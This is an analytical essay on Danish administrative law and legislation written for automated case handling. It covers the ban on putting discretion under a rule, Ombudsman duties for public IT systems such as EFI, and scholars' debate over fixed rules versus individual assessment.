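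During the covid-19 pandemic, the authorities had similarly paid 1,000 kroner to 2.2 million people within eight days. People qualified if they had received any of the listed public benefits for April 2020, and anyone the registers had missed could apply. Like Barsel.dk, both schemes relied on recent facts that an authority had already recorded. Eligibility for early pension depended on a person's whole working life, so the drafters could not have used the same method even with more time. The agency gives no error rates for either payment and cites only successful examples.

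Some working methods have changed since 2020. STAR now normally consults Udbetaling Danmark about whether an IT system can handle a policy, first while the policy is taking shape and again before the public consultation. Under a 2024 agreement on municipal finances, the Ministry of Employment, the Ministry of Finance and Local Government Denmark (the association of municipalities) also decided to develop templates for involving Udbetaling Danmark and ATP early, which are meant to document IT considerations and implementation costs. The agency does not link these changes to early pension, but they could reveal a problem like the income rule before a bill reaches Parliament.

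Digitaliseringsstyrelsen left open whether the government should revise the programme itself. It warned that stricter requirements would take up more of the ministries' time, and advised weighing the extra time against the benefits and avoiding duplicate duties. It also suggested defining more precisely when a bill matters enough to citizens or businesses to justify the extra work.

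## What happens to discretion and legal protection when laws are written for automation?

When a Danish act requires an authority to assess each case individually, the authority may not save time by adopting its own rule and applying it to everybody. Danish lawyers call this the ban on putting "discretion under a rule" (*skøn under regel*). Parliament, however, can amend the act to replace the discretion with a fixed rule.

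Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev (2023), in *Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige*, illustrate the ban with an imaginary rule that assigns a fixed legal result to each combination of length of unemployment, education and age. Such a rule is practical, but an authority that follows it breaks the law if Parliament intended an individual assessment. Citing a 2020 book by Motzfeldt, Jøren Ullits and Jens Kjellerup, they add that even a simple spreadsheet that turns a few criteria into an answer is unlawful unless caseworkers really use the answer only as guidance.

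Some Danish job centres have tried a program called ASTA, which compared 50 facts about newly unemployed people with historical data and marked each person green, yellow or red according to their risk of long-term unemployment. Researchers interviewed four caseworkers at one job centre for a 2022 study. The caseworkers could not always explain the colour and were unsure whether the program judged the risk better than they did. The sample is very small, but a caseworker who does not understand a recommendation can hardly test it or give the citizen proper reasons for following it.

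An authority may develop a settled practice, and the principle of equality obliges it to decide comparable cases the same way, but someone must still check that each new case is comparable. The Agency for Digital Government advises ministries to go further and turn settled practice into objective criteria. An authority that did this on its own could break the ban, but Parliament can do it lawfully. For early pension, Parliament gave caseworkers no power to help a worn-out applicant who lacks the required seniority.

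### The same law for paper and computers

Most of Motzfeldt's work is about the general administrative law that applies whichever kind of rule Parliament has chosen. In *An emerging new sub-discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, a lecture given in Italy in March 2024, Motzfeldt (2024) identified two starting points in the leading Danish cases. The first is that administrative law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies equally to paper and computers unless a statute provides otherwise. The second is that each public body is responsible for organising its work so that it complies with the law.

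Most of these cases come from the Ombudsman. Denmark has no administrative courts, and few people sue public authorities. In *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark*, Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen (2018) note that an influential handbook cites more than 700 Ombudsman opinions but fewer than 300 court rulings. The opinions are not binding, but authorities generally follow them.

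Motzfeldt derives from these opinions a principle she calls administrative law by design, which requires an authority to choose and build its systems so that they support compliance with the law. An early example is the University of Copenhagen's filing system for student grants, which the Ombudsman criticised in 2006. Staff made the decisions themselves, but they could search the system only by a student's national identification number, so they could not look up earlier decisions made under the same provision. The Ombudsman therefore doubted that they could treat like cases alike.

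The Ombudsman's 2014 opinion on EFI, the debt-collection system, added a more demanding duty. The Ombudsman had heard about the project while it was under way, asked the ministry for information and offered to help, but the tax authorities still put EFI into operation without a proper description of what it did. It then violated the rules on debt recovery, the Data Protection Act and citizens' right to be heard before a decision.

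Under the opinion, before an authority uses a new system, it must map the types of cases the system will affect and the steps in handling them. It must then find out which rules apply to those cases and steps, and make sure that the design and programming support compliance with them. Legal experts must be available in all important phases, including specification of requirements, procurement and testing. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen call this process a good administration impact assessment. The authority remains responsible even if a private company builds the system or several authorities share it.

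A 2015 report by the government's legal adviser showed that the tax authority had little reliable documentation of EFI and did not fully know which decisions the system made when it handled cases automatically.

The Ministry of Finance drew a different lesson in 2017, when it used EFI to argue for simpler laws. The two explanations are compatible, since simple rules are easier to map and program. But EFI also violated the right to be heard, which was not one of the special rules for different kinds of debt that the ministry complained about, so digitalisation-ready legislation would not have prevented that mistake.

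According to Motzfeldt, the Ombudsman added two further duties in 2022. Authorities must test a new or updated system sufficiently before they use it, and must then monitor it continuously. She explains this development partly by authorities' claims that their IT systems made it impossible to comply with the law, an excuse the Ombudsman had repeatedly rejected.

Motzfeldt describes the resulting principles as binding or close to becoming so. The Ombudsman has cited the 2019 book on administrative law by design that she wrote with Azad Taheri Abkenar in his opinions. This gives her account authority, but also means that his later opinions are not fully independent confirmation of it.

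An authority makes the impact assessment when it develops or buys a system, to find out what the law requires of that system. It is separate from the implementation assessment that ministries write for their bills. In December 2023, the Danish Institute for Human Rights recommended that the law require an assessment of how digital systems aimed at citizens affect their rights, and that the results be made public.

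### Representation and unchecked data

An example from Motzfeldt's lecture shows how a digital system can weaken a right that Parliament has left in place. Under section 8 of the Public Administration Act, citizens may have somebody else represent them in a case. Parliament has made digital self-service compulsory in many areas. If a system accepts only the citizen's own digital identity and has no function for a power of attorney, a daughter cannot apply on her father's behalf unless he gives her his login.

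The Ombudsman has consistently told authorities to build access for representatives into their digital systems or let representatives use another channel. The government's digital strategy for 2022 to 2025 included improvements to the public power-of-attorney solution, but in March 2024 Motzfeldt still counted the lack of access for representatives among the most frequent problems. The second principle of the 2018 agreement, which requires other channels for people who cannot use digital ones, covers only part of the problem, because people who are good with computers may also want a lawyer to handle their case.

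The other example is the reuse of data. Since 2021, platforms such as Airbnb have reported their users' rental income through a system the Danish tax authorities developed. The system forwards the figures to the income register, eIndkomst, which supplies data to systems at more than 150 other public bodies. Udbetaling Danmark, for example, uses the register to calculate benefits and look for fraud.

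The Ombudsman found that the authorities had not adequately controlled the quality of these data. This put at risk their compliance with the duty to investigate, which requires an authority to ensure that its decision has a sufficient and correct basis. He said the tax authorities should map the whole chain of systems, contact the bodies responsible for the other systems, and decide where in the chain errors would be prevented or corrected, but he did not require a check at any particular stage.

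The agreement's fourth principle encourages this kind of reuse, usually for good reason, since it spares citizens from reporting the same income several times. But a wrong figure in eIndkomst can affect both a tax bill and a benefit, whereas an error on a paper form normally affects only one case. Each authority may also assume that another has checked the figure. Even an objective criterion such as an income limit can lead to a wrong decision if the income figure is wrong.

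### Equal treatment or a decision that fits?

Supporters and critics of fixed rules both appeal to legal protection. Johan Næser, a doctoral student at Aarhus University, explained why in a lecture on 9 February 2024. *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (Næser, 2024) distinguishes two parts of the traditional Danish concept, *retssikkerhed*. One part is equality and regularity, which let people foresee how an authority will decide, and the other is adapting the decision to the individual's situation. Næser connects this tension to Bentzon's old contrast between discretion and rule.

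The early pension applicant who was less than a week short of 44 years of seniority shows a benefit and a drawback of removing discretion. The limit was known in advance and was the same for everybody, and no caseworker could favour one applicant over another. But nobody could consider how little was missing either. With discretion, a caseworker could have granted the third year of pension, but the next applicant, perhaps a month short, would have asked for the same.

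Speed is another advantage of fixed rules. The authorities could hardly have made the pandemic payments so quickly if caseworkers had first had to assess each person's needs. This efficiency benefits people who are waiting for money as well as the state.

Næser also looks for solutions between the two extremes. A system can apply fixed rules to most cases and leave some cases, or parts of them, to caseworkers, or it can use machine learning to compare a new case with earlier discretionary decisions. He points out that the second method may resemble discretion but isn't. If an authority simply followed the result, it would probably come close to breaking the ban on putting discretion under a rule, because a prediction of what caseworkers usually decide would replace the individual assessment.

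For *Fra skøn til algoritme* (2018), Lise Justesen and Ursula Plesner, who later co-wrote the early pension study, interviewed 36 public managers and supplemented the interviews with government documents. They found that advocates of digitalisation-ready legislation tended to present caseworkers' discretion as a source of arbitrariness and inefficiency, and algorithms as the solution. One manager argued that a machine gives citizens the same result whether they live in Frederikshavn or Nakskov, two towns at opposite ends of the country. Another, from the Agency for Digital Government, wanted automated "main roads" for most cases and called the use of discretion in those cases a bad habit.

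Some managers had doubts. One said that politicians would have to accept simple rules that sometimes lead to unreasonable results. Another compared a poor caseworker, who might make 200 decisions a year, with a small programming error that gives 250,000 people the wrong result. Automation also changed the caseworkers' jobs. One manager said hers had become call-centre staff, and Justesen and Plesner expect that such employees will sometimes administer rules they consider unfair.

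The study draws only on interviews with managers, so it is better evidence of how they talked about discretion than of how caseworkers used it. It does not measure whether human decisions were more arbitrary than automated ones. The position in the 2018 agreement was also more careful than that of some managers, since it accepted professional discretion where a case needs it.

### Has technology-neutral law eroded?

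Michael Gøtze of the University of Copenhagen's law faculty doubts that administrative law is as technology-neutral as the Ombudsman and others maintain. In *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (2024), he argues that Parliament now writes rules with computers in mind, so technology has already shaped citizens' rights before an authority applies the supposedly neutral principles.

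He accepts that the policy can bring faster and more uniform decisions, but worries that laws made to suit computers will fit people less well, which he calls "squareization". Discretionary rules also let authorities learn from experience and adjust their practice, whereas a mistake in a fixed rule may remain until Parliament amends it. Gøtze thinks the agreement contains too few examples of when discretion is appropriate, and wants broader criteria for choosing between discretionary and fixed rules. Much Danish legislation implements EU law, and he and Næser both add that EU lawmakers may not share Denmark's ambition to write laws for automation.

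Gøtze objects, among other things, that the explanatory notes need not state that Parliament has chosen to do without discretion. Ministries must justify departures from the seven principles, so a ministry may have to defend keeping discretion but can present a bill that removes it as compliant. This seems a real weakness, but a short compulsory explanation of why discretion was removed could reduce it.

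Gøtze's most concrete example is the new system for valuing property for tax purposes. Denmark has about 2.3 million property owners. In September 2023, the Property Assessment Agency began sending out digitally produced preliminary valuations, many of them obviously wrong. The valuations could affect people's taxes, but Parliament had ruled out complaints until the final valuation. The agency could reopen cases on its own initiative, but Gøtze considers this a poor substitute for complaints because the agency may do so arbitrarily. In May 2024, the Ombudsman cautiously criticised the agency's quality work and data checks before the launch.

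The example shows that Parliament may weaken protection to make a large digital system manageable. It may not refute technology neutrality as Motzfeldt describes it, because her version allows statutory exceptions and Parliament made one. Gøtze concedes that the principles may be unchanged within the area where they apply. His stronger point is that this area can shrink, and treating digital and paper processes alike does little to help citizens who cannot complain.

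Gøtze does not count how many discretionary provisions Parliament has removed since 2018, so the extent of the erosion is uncertain. He also fears that algorithms will calculate results "in a largely inexplicable way". This concern applies more to programs like ASTA than to programs that apply published criteria, because an authority should be able to explain each step of the latter. But as EFI showed, an authority can lose track even of rules programmed on its behalf.

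### Motzfeldt's proposals

Motzfeldt has commented little on the 2018 agreement directly, apart from the study she wrote with Røhl and Plesner. In her 2024 lecture, she cites the guidance on digitalisation-ready legislation only in a footnote about self-service. In the abstract of her 2019 article *Towards a Legislative Reform in Denmark?*, she asks whether Parliament is likely to reform administrative law within a decade, as it did after earlier changes in the public sector, but she does not mention the agreement. It would be wrong to treat Gøtze's criticism of the policy as hers.

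She comes closest in the Danish chapter of a 2024 report from the Nordic Council of Ministers, which she wrote with Adam Hyldkrog Lindberg. The sections on governance, digital strategy and its challenges do not discuss the agreement, but they explain when digitalisation requires new legislation. An authority needs a basis in statute if a system departs from existing rules, and the more heavily the system burdens citizens, the more precise that basis must be. In 2015, for example, the Ombudsman found that Frederiksberg municipality had no legal basis for requiring people to use its self-service system to complain about parking charges. This view is compatible with the basic idea of the 2018 agreement. If automation requires different rules, Parliament should adopt them openly instead of leaving an authority or its supplier to program them.

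Several of her proposals aim to keep authorities in control of their systems. In 2018, she and Næsborg-Andersen argued that a private company may program a decision-making system only from detailed legal interpretations approved by the authority, and that the contract must give the authority full insight into how the system works. Her chapter with Lindberg describes what can happen without such control. When the Ombudsman asked three municipalities in 2020 about errors in their shared sickness benefit system, the municipalities had to involve KOMBIT, the company that had bought it for them. The system made up to DKK 110 million in wrong payments between November 2019 and March 2022.

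In *Udviklingsjurister er afgørende for it i det offentlige*, a 2023 interview from the law firm Horten, Motzfeldt called for lawyers who take responsibility in advance for making an IT system lawful. She said they should tell developers which assessments and checks to make, in language that both developers and authorities understand. She also argued that regulation is growing in places where lawyers are not used to looking, such as technical standards and guidance from European authorities, and rejected the common claim that it lags behind technology.

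Her proposal for administrative courts is older than that interview: an undated article from the news service DK Nyt, based on an interview with Ingeniøren, quotes her while she was still an associate professor. She argued that such courts should include judges with IT expertise. Critical reports from a supervisory body can disappear among other reports, she said, whereas a judgment means "switch off, or fix the system". Birgitte Arent Eiriksson of the think tank Justitia agreed. The acting employment minister, Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, thought that supervision of systems such as Udbetaling Danmark's was generally sufficient.

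Motzfeldt, by then head of the law department at the University of Greenland, returned to the idea in an article with Frederik Waage, a professor of constitutional law. The article, *Fra Hammurabis lov til strukturudvalget for domstolene* (Motzfeldt and Waage, 2026), is about artificial intelligence and other advanced technology, and it uses EFI to show how hard it is to assign responsibility. A commission of inquiry began investigating the tax authorities in 2017, and in 2025 it announced that its 85-chapter report would come out the following year. Motzfeldt and Waage suggest that a permanent body could preserve the commission's expertise.

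For private companies, they favour the existing Maritime and Commercial High Court, where expert members sit with legally trained judges. For public authorities, they leave several options open, including a stronger Ombudsman, the national audit office and administrative courts with technical expertise. They want other disciplines to join the debate while a committee set up in 2025 considers the structure of the courts, including specialised courts and expert judges. They also suggest letting courts stop a harmful technology while a case is under way.

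They present courts as a possible alternative to burdensome EU rules on procedures and documentation. Yet the Danish principles Motzfeldt described in 2024 also rely on mapping, testing and monitoring, a similarity she pointed out herself. A court could enforce those duties but not replace them, because somebody has to find the errors before thousands of people receive wrong decisions.

Expert judges would help most where an authority's system breaks the law, as EFI did, and much less where a system correctly applies a harsh rule. If Parliament has removed discretion from the rule, an administrative court would normally have to uphold the decision against an applicant who misses a limit by a few days.
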